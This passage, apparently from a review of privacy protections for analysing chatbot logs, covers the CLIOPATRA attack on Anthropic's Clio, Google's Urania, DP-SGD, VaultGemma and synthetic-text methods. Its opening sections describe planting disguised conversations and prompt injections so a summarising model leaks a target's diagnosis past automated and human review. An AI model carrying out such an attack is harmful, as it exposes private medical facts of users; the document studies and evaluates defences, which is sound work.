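Human reviewers might have noticed some of them, so the researchers designed a stealthier version of the attack. In this version, the planted conversations vary their wording and the description looks like an ordinary request for help with a research paper. With Claude, about 15% of those descriptions mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms, down from 100%. The attacker could answer for 25% of targets, down from 26%. The researchers did not test whether people would overlook the disguised descriptions.

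### The dispute over whether the attack is practical

The attack becomes much less effective as the sample grows, because the planted conversations are less likely to land in the target's cluster. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker could get an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The answers were still always correct. The pilot studies were two and a half times larger than the biggest test, so the rate for them might be even lower.

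The tests also placed the target's conversation in the sample, which a real attacker could not do. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 1,000. The attacker would have to plant about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Even if the attack succeeded 2% of the time when it was included, the chance of learning that person's disease would be about 1 in 50,000.

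Anthropic makes a similar argument in the appendix. It publishes the sampling period only after a study ends, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. The planted text would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and pass both automated and human review. The company considers this possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

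Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this argument. Outside researchers know their own questions in advance, and they or people close to them could plant conversations to match. Anthropic considered the risk of a malicious researcher, but mainly one who might design a study to extract private facts, which staff could detect when testing the questions on WildChat. A researcher who planted conversations but asked harmless questions would pass that test, because the planted text would not be in WildChat. METR's sampling period included a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after, which suggests that a partner can sometimes also estimate when conversations will be sampled.

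The two sides also disagree about how hard it is to plant text on a large scale. The researchers point to Anthropic's own reports of similar activity. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes "industrial-scale campaigns", often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, to copy Claude's abilities into rival models. It reports that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by 90–99%. Large numbers of fake conversations are clearly possible, but the people running these campaigns expect to gain a valuable AI model. Few people would spend as much to learn an acquaintance's diagnosis, although a government pursuing a dissident might.

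Anthropic seems right that the attack is a poor way to learn about a chosen individual from a large random sample, but the researchers' argument is stronger than Anthropic's for small or narrowly selected samples. A study of conversations about one illness in one month would include far fewer unrelated conversations that could separate the planted ones from the target's. Safety researchers will often want samples like that.

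The Imperial audit cannot settle this disagreement, because the filters could easily pass its test and still fail the one in *CLIOPATRA*. The audit tested whether skilled outsiders could identify people from real clusters when, as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with the input. *CLIOPATRA* used invented patients and a copy of the tool without Anthropic's staff review to test whether the filters still work after tampering. When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filtering and access restrictions.

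Kairouz also helped to design Urania, a differentially private alternative that withstood the attack better, so the researchers are not neutral about the remedy. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have also published studies of chatbot use that rely on layered filters. Annamalai and colleagues argue that planted text could affect those systems too, but they have not tested this. One of OpenAI's systems publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users, but an attacker with enough accounts could control most of a group. However, extracting a disease or a secret key would be much harder because the system uses a fixed list of labels and never writes free descriptions.

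Anthropic's plan to raise the minimum number of users should make planting more difficult. With a minimum of 500, an attacker would need 499 accounts instead of 49. If the summarising model still read only 50 conversations from each cluster, it would also miss the target's conversation nine times out of ten. When it did read that conversation, the published description could still reveal the target's medical history.

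## Summaries of conversations with a differential privacy guarantee

Google's Urania also describes groups of chatbot conversations in plain English, but the model that writes the descriptions receives only a few keywords selected by a differentially private count, not the conversations themselves. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present it in *URANIA* as the first method to summarise conversations with a formal privacy guarantee. At every setting they tested, however, either ε was very large or the summaries missed most of the topics.

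### From conversations to keywords

Suppose the woman who pasted in her sister's diagnosis had used a chatbot that Urania analyses. A language model summarizes her conversation in a sentence of up to 20 words, and a second model turns the sentence into an embedding. Up to this point, Urania works much like Clio.

Urania then groups the embeddings with a differentially private version of k-means. Ordinary k-means calculates the centre of each cluster exactly, so one unusual conversation can move it. The private version adds noise to the calculation and outputs only the centres, because a list of which conversations belong together would depend too much on any single conversation. Software inside the company assigns every conversation to its nearest centre.

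Next, Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and drops any cluster whose noisy count is below a threshold. Because of the noise, one conversation can change a cluster's chance of appearing only slightly, whereas under Clio's exact minimum it can determine whether the cluster appears.

Urania samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. A program counts how often the model picked each keyword and adds noise to the counts. One conversation can change at most five counts by 1 each, so the noise has a scale of 5/ε. A model then writes a title and a two-sentence description from the keywords with the highest noisy counts.

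The sister's disease can reach the model that writes the description only if it is on the list and common enough to stand out from the noise. At ε = 1 for the keyword counts, the largest noise among 200 keywords would typically be about 25, so a word that nobody used could appear to have 25 mentions. At ε = 5, the largest noise would be about 5.

The noise can also push an empty cluster above the size threshold. Urania then gives it random keywords, and the model generates a summary of conversations that never took place. A higher threshold makes this rarer but removes more of the small clusters that contain real conversations.

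### Why nobody has to trust the model that writes the summaries

Writing the description is post-processing, because the model works only from keywords that are already differentially private. ε stays the same even if the model ignores its instructions or an attacker has tampered with it. By contrast, Clio's summarising model reads text derived from the conversations, so its users have to trust it to leave out private details.

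The model that picks Urania's keywords reads the conversations, so a prompt injection could make it pick the wrong keywords. But it handles each conversation separately, and each conversation can add at most five keywords from the list to the count. Someone who planted thousands of conversations could put misleading words into a description, but could not weaken the guarantee for anyone else's conversation, because differential privacy has to hold whatever the rest of the dataset contains.

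The keyword list needs protection too if it comes from users' conversations, since a rare word on the list could expose the person who typed it. In their main tests, Liu and colleagues had software pick the most distinctive words from each conversation and used partition selection to remove the rare ones. A language model then cut the list to about 200. They also tried a list made from WildChat, a public dataset, so making that list used no privacy budget.

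### Adding up ε

Urania uses the conversations in four ways, and basic composition adds up the costs:

ε_total = ε_clustering + ε_sizes + ε_keywords + ε_list.

Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so it affects one cluster size and one set of keyword counts. By parallel composition, the total privacy loss from the sizes and keyword counts therefore doesn't grow with the number of clusters. The final step adds no privacy loss.

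The paper's theorem covers the first three terms and treats the list as given. In the setting that Liu and colleagues label "high privacy", clustering uses ε = 2, and the keyword counts, the cluster sizes and making the list use 1 each, for a total of 5. An ε of 5 rules out very little, and it covers only a single conversation, so somebody with 50 conversations would have a total of 250. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

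The proof also seems to leave out a smaller privacy loss. Urania takes a fixed number of conversations from each large cluster, so adding one to the sample can push another out. That can change ten keyword counts instead of five. In the worst case, this almost doubles the ε for the keyword counts, which would bring the "high privacy" total to nearly 6. Including each conversation in the sample independently, with a fixed probability, would avoid the problem.

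### How much Urania misses

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million chatbot conversations. Clio's code was not public, so they built a simplified version for comparison and treated its summaries as correct. They used topic-modelling software to extract topics from both sets of summaries, then measured what they call topic coverage, which is how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found.

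| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topic coverage | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | none | no guarantee | 0.907 | not reported |
| "Very low privacy" | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| "Low privacy" | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| "Medium privacy" | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| "High privacy" | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

The totals include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list. Even without noise, Urania misses about 9% of the topics, probably in part because 200 keywords cannot describe everything people discuss.

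Most of the remaining loss seems to come from the clustering. As ε falls, the private k-means produces fewer useful centres, and some are so far from any real conversation that their clusters are empty. The number of clusters drops from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest.

The loss is also uneven. Moving from the loosest privacy setting to the next loosest reduces the number of clusters by only 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though their test can't show which kinds. If it leaves out unusual conversations, safety researchers would lose the most interesting clusters first.

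A better keyword list recovers some of the coverage. At the "low privacy" setting, a list chosen by a language model raised coverage from 0.461 to 0.589. The public list from WildChat raised it to 0.514, without using the ε of 1 that a private list requires. But WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both contain general chatbot use, and a public list might work less well for a company whose users have more specialised problems.

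### Why a model judge preferred the private summaries

The last column of the table seems to contradict the fall in coverage. Liu and colleagues showed a language model individual conversations, each with two descriptions, one from Urania and one from the simplified Clio. The model chose Urania's description 62–70% of the time across all the settings and keyword lists. It chose Urania's 64% of the time even at the strictest setting, where 92% of the topics had disappeared.

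This is possible because the judge only compares two descriptions of the same conversation. Urania assigns every conversation to a cluster, even when the match is poor, so these comparisons don't reveal that thousands of other clusters are missing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge may also favour broad descriptions because they look comprehensive.

When the judge scored the descriptions separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5, where 1 means very poor. Low scores were to be expected, because a description of 150 conversations will usually be a poor summary of any one of them. But they mean that when the judge compared two descriptions, it was mostly choosing between two poor ones.

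In some of the paper's examples, Urania does worse than the preference figures suggest. In one, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues think the word "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list, and say that human judges might notice such losses better than a model does.

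They also measured how similar in meaning each of Urania's descriptions was to the nearest one from the simplified Clio. This similarity stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 and was highest at the strictest setting. It can remain high because 300 broad descriptions can each resemble something in a much longer list, even if most of that list has no counterpart among the 300.

Topic coverage matters most for finding unexpected harms, because an auditor can investigate a vague description further but won't know to look for a cluster that has disappeared. Even perfect coverage would only match what the simplified Clio found, and clustering already misses rare problems. Urania is even more likely to miss a new trick for getting around safeguards, because the phrase that identifies it has to be common enough to pass partition selection and then be among the 200 keywords kept.

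### Later comparisons by Google researchers

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an analyst could answer specific questions from Urania's output. On WildChat, an AI agent using only that output answered 6–7% of the questions correctly at ε between 1 and 10, compared with 53–63% using the paper's own system, also called SHIP. The system starts from the analyst's questions, identifies which characteristics of each conversation they concern, and releases an artificial table of labels with similar patterns to the real table.

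SHIP has an advantage in this test because it was designed to answer such questions. Urania puts each conversation in one cluster, so it cannot directly show, for example, which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. Chen and colleagues say SHIP may also have benefited because the reference answers used the same three-level system of categories.

They also had an agent write reports answering broader questions about a set of artificial conversations. At ε = 1, 65.3% of the statements based on Urania's output were correct, but they covered only 17.7% of the findings in the reference answers. Like the topic coverage result, this suggests that much of what Urania reports is right but that it leaves out most of what is there. The test did not measure how well either system discovers patterns nobody anticipated, and an analyst has to give SHIP the questions in advance.

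Many of Urania's designers have since built a replacement, CALLIOPE. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Urania's quality "degrades rapidly" at small ε, and the new system removes the embeddings and private clustering. A language model picks keywords for each conversation, and partition selection removes the rare ones. A model then proposes topics based on the remaining keywords and their noisy counts, and assigns each conversation to a topic. CALLIOPE repeats this within each topic to find narrower ones.

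CALLIOPE did better than Urania in tests where a judge had to match a group of texts to the right description. Human raters and several model judges also favoured it overall in side-by-side comparisons. Running it on a dataset of a million short texts cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania. But the six datasets contained material such as banking queries, tweets and film reviews rather than conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. The guarantee also still covers one document rather than one person.

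CALLIOPE also fails differently, because the model proposes topics from its general knowledge if no keyword survives the noise. The list will then look sensible even if it contains nothing learned from the data. A noisy count can show that few conversations belong to a proposed topic, but it can't reveal a harm that the model didn't propose.

### The planted-conversation attack on Urania

Liu and colleagues' own privacy test was weak. They made sets of artificial conversations, some of which included one about a sensitive medical subject, and checked whether the summaries revealed its presence. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Because the attack barely worked even on the simplified Clio, which lacks a differential privacy guarantee, the test provides little evidence of how well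 Urania protects privacy.

*CLIOPATRA*, the attack that extracted diseases from Clio's summaries, is a harder test of Urania. Annamalai and colleagues ran it at ε = 25 and ε = 50. The table shows how often the attacker was right when it chose to name a disease.

| Models running the system | Urania at ε = 25 | Urania at ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
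| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

These values of ε are far too large to give a meaningful formal guarantee, since ε = 25 allows one conversation to change the probability of a given output by a factor of about 72 billion. Annamalai and colleagues chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's automated privacy reviewer, which had detected none of the leaks. They say such values are likely to be inadequate in practice.

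The noise still gave the target some protection at ε = 25. Suppose half of ε goes to the keyword counts and each conversation can add five keywords. The target's disease has a true count of 1, and the other 46 diseases in the test each have a count of 0. Noise would raise each of those zero counts to 1 or more about 8% of the time, so there would usually be three or four false candidates. At ε = 50, the chance is about 0.7% for each disease, and there would usually be no false candidates.

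The attacker may have gained nothing at ε = 25. In a related test on Clio, where the attacker also knew five symptoms, guessing from the known facts alone was right about 53% of the time. If that rate applies here too, an attacker would have done at least as well by ignoring Urania's output. At the "high privacy" setting, a single mention of a disease would be lost among noisy counts of up to about 18.

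Annamalai and colleagues also made the system easier to attack. They removed the minimum cluster size, put every disease on the keyword list, and published the surviving keywords themselves instead of a model-written description. The full version of Urania would probably leak less. Their results support using differential privacy against planted text, but they don't show that useful summaries are possible at an ε small enough for the guarantee itself to offer meaningful protection.

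### Google's study of image requests

In November 2026, Google researchers Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, which used Urania to study how people use Nano Banana, the image generator in Google's Gemini chatbot. They drew a random sample from 90 days in early 2026 and kept 2.1 million conversations, containing 5.2 million prompts. No researcher looked at an image or an individual prompt.

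Urania sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters in five categories: social and viral images, marketing, product pictures, architecture and education. The cluster titles are much more specific than the examples from 2025. Two of them are "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores" and "Visualizing Complex Organic Chemistry Structures and Reactions".

The researchers also had a model answer yes-or-no questions about 21 features of each conversation, then published the percentages for groups of conversations. In nearly 80% of the social and viral conversations, users asked for an image that included people. Memes and jokes were surprisingly rare in this category, and users started from scratch about twice as often as they asked for a small change. Most of the marketing work was for brands Gemini did not recognise, which may mean people were designing material for new businesses.

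The broad patterns are probably more reliable than the country rankings. Somalia ranks first for requests about lighting, at 28.4%, but a country needed just over 100 such conversations to qualify. If Somalia barely qualified, sampling error could move its figure by about five percentage points, enough to drop it to seventh. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the model's labels by reading the conversations, and they treat the results as directional. They also relied on text, so they could learn very little from a prompt such as "make this look like this", typed next to two uploaded photos.

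The study was not designed to find harm, and its filters would have hidden much of it. The researchers left out conversations that fitted none of their categories. Among the recreational clusters, they kept only those that matched trends they already knew from the press and social media. If many people had asked for sexual images of classmates, Urania might have produced a cluster of these requests, but the published results would probably not have included it.

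### Whether the study's privacy claims match the theorem

Tucker-Ray and colleagues report a total ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero for each conversation. This guarantee is far stronger than any in the 2025 evaluation. One conversation can change the probability of any result by at most about 4%, and even a user with 50 conversations in the data has a total ε of at most 2.

Random sampling makes such a small ε possible. The total ε depends on the fraction of conversations sampled and on ε₀, the ε used to analyse the sample. The paper gives neither, but its other figures limit what they could be. People had generated about 50 billion images with Nano Banana by May 2026. At roughly 2.5 prompts per conversation and one image per prompt, that is 20 billion conversations, so a sample of 2.1 million would include at least one in 10,000. ε₀ could then be no more than about 6 if the total is to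 stay at 0.04. That is close to the "high privacy" setting, although it also has to cover all the questions about features, countries and languages. With millions of conversations in the sample, many of the counts could be accurate at this ε₀.

The claimed ε is therefore believable, but, as with OpenAI's usage statistics, it holds only while nobody knows which conversations are in the sample. If an observer knew that a particular conversation was included, the guarantee against that observer would be ε₀ instead of 0.04.

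The δ of zero is harder to reconcile with Urania's published theorem. The theorem includes a δ above zero for the private clustering, and making a private keyword list with partition selection adds another. Sampling makes δ smaller but cannot reduce it to zero. Google may have used a different clustering method and a public keyword list, or rounded a tiny δ down. The paper doesn't explain which, and it cites only the 2025 version of Urania for its method. Google would need to publish the sampling rate, the clustering code and how it divided the privacy budget before outsiders could check the claim.

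## Training on private text and releasing synthetic transcripts

A researcher needs examples to train a filter for dangerous conversations, and counts and cluster titles don't provide them. Under differential privacy, a developer can train the filter on its logs and publish the filter instead of the logs. It can also publish synthetic transcripts, which a model writes to resemble real conversations.

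### Training with DP-SGD

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the many numbers its behaviour depends on. At each step, software calculates how the model's error on each example in a batch would change with each parameter. The result for one example is its gradient. Ordinary training averages the gradients in the batch and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, and ordinary training doesn't limit how much one record can change the model.

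DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, sets such a limit. For each example i in the batch, the software calculates the gradient gᵢ separately and shrinks it if its length is above a cap, C:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).

It adds up the capped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size, b. The parameters θ then change as follows, where η sets the size of the step:

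θ_new = θ − η · (ḡ₁ + ḡ₂ + … + ḡ_b + noise)/b.

One example can change the summed gradient by at most C, so each step is a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. An accounting program computes the total ε across all steps. It accounts for each example appearing in only some randomly chosen batches, and it gives a smaller total than the general composition formulas.

The noise does more damage to a model than to a table of counts, because DP-SGD adds separate noise to the gradient for every parameter. With d parameters, the noise in the averaged gradient has a typical length of σC√d/b. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start. Google used σ = 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 examples, so the noise was about 4% as long as the cap. With batches of 1,000, it would have been 19 times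 as long as the cap.

A developer with a few thousand incident logs can't make batches that large, but it can train far fewer parameters. To build a classifier that recognises when a conversation is turning towards self-harm, for example, it could leave an existing language model unchanged and train only 10,000 new parameters on top. With the same σ and batches of 1,000, the noise would be about 6% of the cap, although a small dataset needs a larger σ because each example appears in a larger share of the batches. Other companies could then run the published classifier on their own traffic without seeing any of the conversations it was trained on.

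Standard DP-SGD protects each example separately. If someone has 20 conversations in the incident logs, the privacy bound for all of them together is 20ε, unless the developer combines each user's conversations into a single gradient before clipping it. Other companies will also want to know how many real cases the classifier misses, and publishing an error rate measured on private logs uses more of the privacy budget.

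### VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest openly available language model with a differential privacy guarantee for all its training. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). It is weaker for a document that fills several sequences or appears more than once in the training data. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record, so the guarantee for a short document with seven copies is only ε ≤ 14.

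Much of the guarantee comes from randomly sampling the training data. The data would fill roughly 13 billion sequences, so each sequence appeared in about four of the 100,000 batches. The guarantee would weaken to about ε = 25 against an observer who knew which batches contained a given sequence. The real leakage is probably lower than either figure suggests, because the calculation assumes that the observer sees the parameters after every step, but Google published only the final ones.

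The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of two ordinary models, one recent and one from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That seems fair overall, though VaultGemma scores well below GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Differential privacy probably doesn't account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and data.

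The researchers also tested whether the model had memorised its training text by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with small changes. It never did, while every ordinary Gemma model sometimes did. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but the test would not detect subtler traces of a document.

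Nobody seems to have released a larger successor. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), an audit, still used VaultGemma as its example of a model with private pretraining. Google's more recent work concentrates on fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), the company has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters under differential privacy, on thousands of machines. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented a way for businesses to fine-tune models on their own data under differential privacy.

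### Sampling from a privately trained generator

The most direct way to make synthetic transcripts is to fine-tune a public model on real ones with DP-SGD, then use it to generate new ones. Generation is post-processing, so ε is the same whether the developer generates one transcript or a million.

Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) tested this on real chatbot use in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 180,000 user instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public set of conversations that Urania's designers later used. They then generated a million synthetic instructions with the model.

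The synthetic instructions covered roughly the right subjects, but in the wrong proportions, so the researchers added a filter. They sorted the synthetic instructions into 1,000 clusters and assigned each real instruction to the cluster with the nearest centre. They then counted the real instructions in each cluster, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count, and drew synthetic instructions from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count. The filter raised the total ε only from 5.94 to 5.98. The average count was 180, so the noise barely affected most counts, but it could easily reduce a count of five to zero.

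Yu and colleagues tested how useful the instructions were by having GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them and training a smaller LLaMA model on the results. GPT-4 then compared this model's replies with those of a similar model trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks.

| Instructions used for training | ε per instruction | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | none needed | 50% |
| Real, with DP-SGD for the final model | 5.94 | 60.7% |
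| Synthetic, no filter | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Synthetic, with filter | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, with filter | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Real, no privacy | no guarantee | 68.9% |

The filtered instructions were almost as good as real ones, and filtering at ε = 2.91 improved them more than doubling ε without filtering. Yu and colleagues' ε covers only the fine-tuning and the filter. They also chose some settings by comparing synthetic text with real text, and trying several settings and keeping the best can leak a little more than ε accounts for.

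Yu and colleagues wanted to let human annotators read synthetic instructions instead of real ones. OpenAI's contractors, who read and rate real ChatGPT conversations, could perhaps work this way too. But Yu and colleagues discarded the chatbots' replies and kept only single instructions, so their output was a list of requests. An investigator who wants to know how a model responded as a conversation got worse would need whole transcripts, which are longer and harder to imitate.

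### Steering a public model with noisy votes

Many of the best models are available only through their owners' servers, so a developer can't fine-tune them with DP-SGD and may not want to send them private text. Private evolution avoids both problems. A public model writes a large pool of candidate texts without access to the private ones. Inside the company, software matches each private text to the most similar candidate, tallies the matches for each candidate, and adds noise to the tallies. The model then writes variations on the candidates with the highest noisy tallies, and the process repeats. Each private text has very little effect on the tallies in any one round, but the ε from every round counts towards the total.

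The method can select only from what the public model generates. Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, point out that removing the noise altogether barely improves the results. In a test they describe on medical abstracts from the PubMed database, a small model trained on the synthetic text correctly predicted the next token of real abstracts 27.9% of the time at ε = 1 and 28.6% without noise. A weaker privacy guarantee would therefore do little to help a safety researcher find a trick that the public model would never generate.

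Pang and colleagues' own method doesn't depend on such proposals. It converts each private text to an embedding, groups the embeddings with a differentially private clustering algorithm, and keeps only the noisy centres of the groups. It then turns each centre into text with a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds. In each round, software compares several versions and keeps the one whose embedding is closest to the centre.

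At ε = 1, this method reached 32.7% on the PubMed test. Training on real abstracts gave 34.6%, and an older model fine-tuned with DP-SGD gave 31.1%. The new method did no better at ε = 4 than at ε = 1, which suggests that most of the remaining gap comes from reducing many abstracts to one centre. A centre represents what a group of texts has in common, so an unusual detail in one text would probably disappear even without noise.

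The method did less well on reviews of papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. A classifier trained on synthetic reviews had to predict which of five scores a real reviewer had given. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 24.9% with one diffusion model and 28.7% with a second. With the second model, fine-tuning by DP-SGD did slightly better, at 29.2%.

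### Adding privacy during generation

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) gives the model private text during generation instead of training the model on it, and limits how much each private document can affect each new token.

A language model writes by scoring every possible next token and then choosing one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. Suppose a developer groups 31 private chats. InvisibleInk computes the scores 32 times, once with each chat as an example to imitate and once with no chat. It measures how much each chat changed the scores and reduces any change larger than C to C. It then averages the changes, adds them to the scores from the run with no chat, and picks a token. It repeats these steps for each new token.

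The random choice of token provides the privacy, so the method adds no other noise. For a text of up to T tokens based on B chats, the privacy loss is at most

ρ = TC²/(2B²τ²),

where τ sets how random the choice is, and a standard formula converts ρ into ε and δ. At ε = 10, δ = 10⁻⁶ and a length of 500 tokens, one chat can multiply or divide the weight of any token by at most about 1.08.

If one of the 31 chats is from the woman who asked about her sister's diagnosis, the name of the disease is almost as unlikely to appear as it would be if the model had never seen her chat. A detail is likely to appear only if many chats share it or the model might well have written it anyway.

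InvisibleInk also keeps the text fluent by choosing only among tokens that are plausible in context. It builds this shortlist from the scores the model gives without seeing any chat, then widens it slightly. A shortlist based on the private scores would break the privacy guarantee, just as an exact cutoff on private counts does.

Vinod and colleagues report that their method needs about an eighth of the computation of earlier ones. They tested it on hospital discharge summaries using MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other. Text generated without any private summaries scored 68.6%. With private summaries in groups of 31, the score was 75.0% at ε = 10 but only 69.2% at ε = 1, which is within the margin of error of the score without private data. The method also needs many records, since each can go in only one group. A thousand chats in groups of 31 would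 produce at most 32 synthetic ones.

### How much the text loses

In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) fine-tuned five language models on book summaries, Reddit posts about suicide and mental illness, and interviews in which relatives described how somebody had died. At ε = 1, grammatical correctness in the text the models generated fell by at least 9%, and two-word diversity, the share of word pairs that are distinct, by at least 10%.

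The paper also reports that the texts became at least 77% shorter, but this figure comes from dividing the longer length by the shorter one. The smallest reduction was about 43%. The table gives the raw scores, with the range across three of the models.

| Measure | Without DP | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of suicide-related posts, in tokens | 144–153 | 62–84 |
| Length of interviews about a death, in tokens | 184–203 | 31–105 |
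| Grammar score, suicide-related posts | 0.54–0.59 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Two-word diversity, interviews | 0.37–0.41 | 0.33–0.37 |
| Accuracy in recognising the cause of death | 0.87–0.88 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Accuracy in recognising a book's genre | 0.31–0.40 | 0.09–0.10 |

The last two rows come from classifiers that the researchers trained on the synthetic texts. Performance at identifying a cause of death barely fell, even though the interviews had lost up to five-sixths of their length, presumably because the remaining words were the important ones, such as a symptom. Accuracy fell by more than two-thirds on the harder task of identifying a book's genre from 227 options. A filter that has to separate self-harm from everything else might therefore still work despite the noise, but one that has to distinguish 200 kinds of misuse probably would not.

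Classification tests can also make bad text look useful. In one of Vinod and colleagues' comparisons, an older method produced fragments of 30 tokens or fewer from business reviews. A classifier trained on these fragments still picked the right type of business out of ten 57% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

*SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on nine medical, financial and legal datasets, at ε between 0.5 and 4. No method was best in every case. In a test of finding drug side effects in patients' posts, a classifier trained on real posts had an F1 score of 82%, and always choosing the most common answer gave 42%. At ε = 4, classifiers trained on synthetic posts scored 61% when the posts came from private evolution and 43% when they were sampled from a privately fine-tuned model. On a set of asylum cases, no private method did significantly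 better than always choosing the most common answer.

These results are much worse than those of Yu and colleagues, probably in part because SynBench had less data. Yu and colleagues had 180,000 instructions, while SynBench's datasets ranged from 620 to about 10,000 documents, many of them long and technical. A developer's collection of serious incidents would probably be closer in size to SynBench's datasets. Increasing ε from 0.5 to 4 often made little difference, and larger models were not reliably better, so neither loosening the privacy guarantee nor using a larger model is an obvious solution.

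### Synthetic text made without differential privacy

Companies sometimes describe text as private simply because a model wrote it. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested whether synthetic text can reveal the data its generator was trained on. They fine-tuned a model on film reviews and news articles, without differential privacy, and had it write new ones. The training data included canaries, texts that researchers plant so they can look for traces of them later. The team prepared 1,000 canaries, added each with probability one half, and repeated each added canary 12 times.

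The attacker saw only the synthetic text and had to work out which canaries had been in the training data. Meeus and colleagues measured success with the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a canary that was present above one that was absent. Guessing gives 0.5, and the attack reached 0.74 for the film reviews and 0.68 for the news. An attacker who could query the model itself scored between 0.91 and 0.999, so releasing the text revealed much less than releasing the model would have.

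The synthetic text rarely contained eight consecutive words from a canary. Runs of four words were more common, but they appeared nearly as often when the canary had not been in the training data. The evidence that a canary had been in the training data was a slight change in how often pairs of words occurred together, which a developer would miss by searching the output for copied sentences. Many vendors rely on a similar check that measures whether any synthetic record is too close to a real one. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) argues that such similarity scores are not a true privacy mechanism, because they have no formal definition of what they protect.

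The model memorised very strange canaries well, such as strings of almost random words, but they left almost no trace in the output because the prompts asked for ordinary film reviews. For the film reviews, the most exposed canaries, with an AUC of 0.76, started like a normal review and then became unusual. Conversations in incident logs may often follow this pattern, for example when someone starts with a routine question and then describes a rare illness or a particular threat.

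A typical user faces less risk than this attack suggests, because most people's words don't appear 12 times in the training data and the attacker also had four comparison models trained on similar text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attack detected at most about one in ten of the canaries, even with 16 copies of each. Still, a developer can't show that synthetic transcripts contain nobody's data just by pointing out that a model wrote them.

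A claim of differential privacy can also apply to one step of a method without covering the finished text. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) use software to remove obvious identifiers from a private post, then have a model write several versions of it in more abstract terms. They add noise to each version's score and choose the version with the highest result. They call this choice a formal DP mechanism, but the noise affects only which version is chosen, and every version comes from the same private post. If all the versions mention the same rare disease, the chosen one will mention it at any ε. Attacks on the finished texts did little better than guessing, which is encouraging, but the stated ε does not apply to those texts. Sun and colleagues left rewriting methods out of SynBench partly because such methods can break the guarantee in this way.

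### Text that the public model has already seen

Even a correct guarantee covers only the private dataset. Nearly all these methods start from a public model, and if that model's original training data included some of the same text, the model may reproduce that text no matter how much noise the developer adds later.

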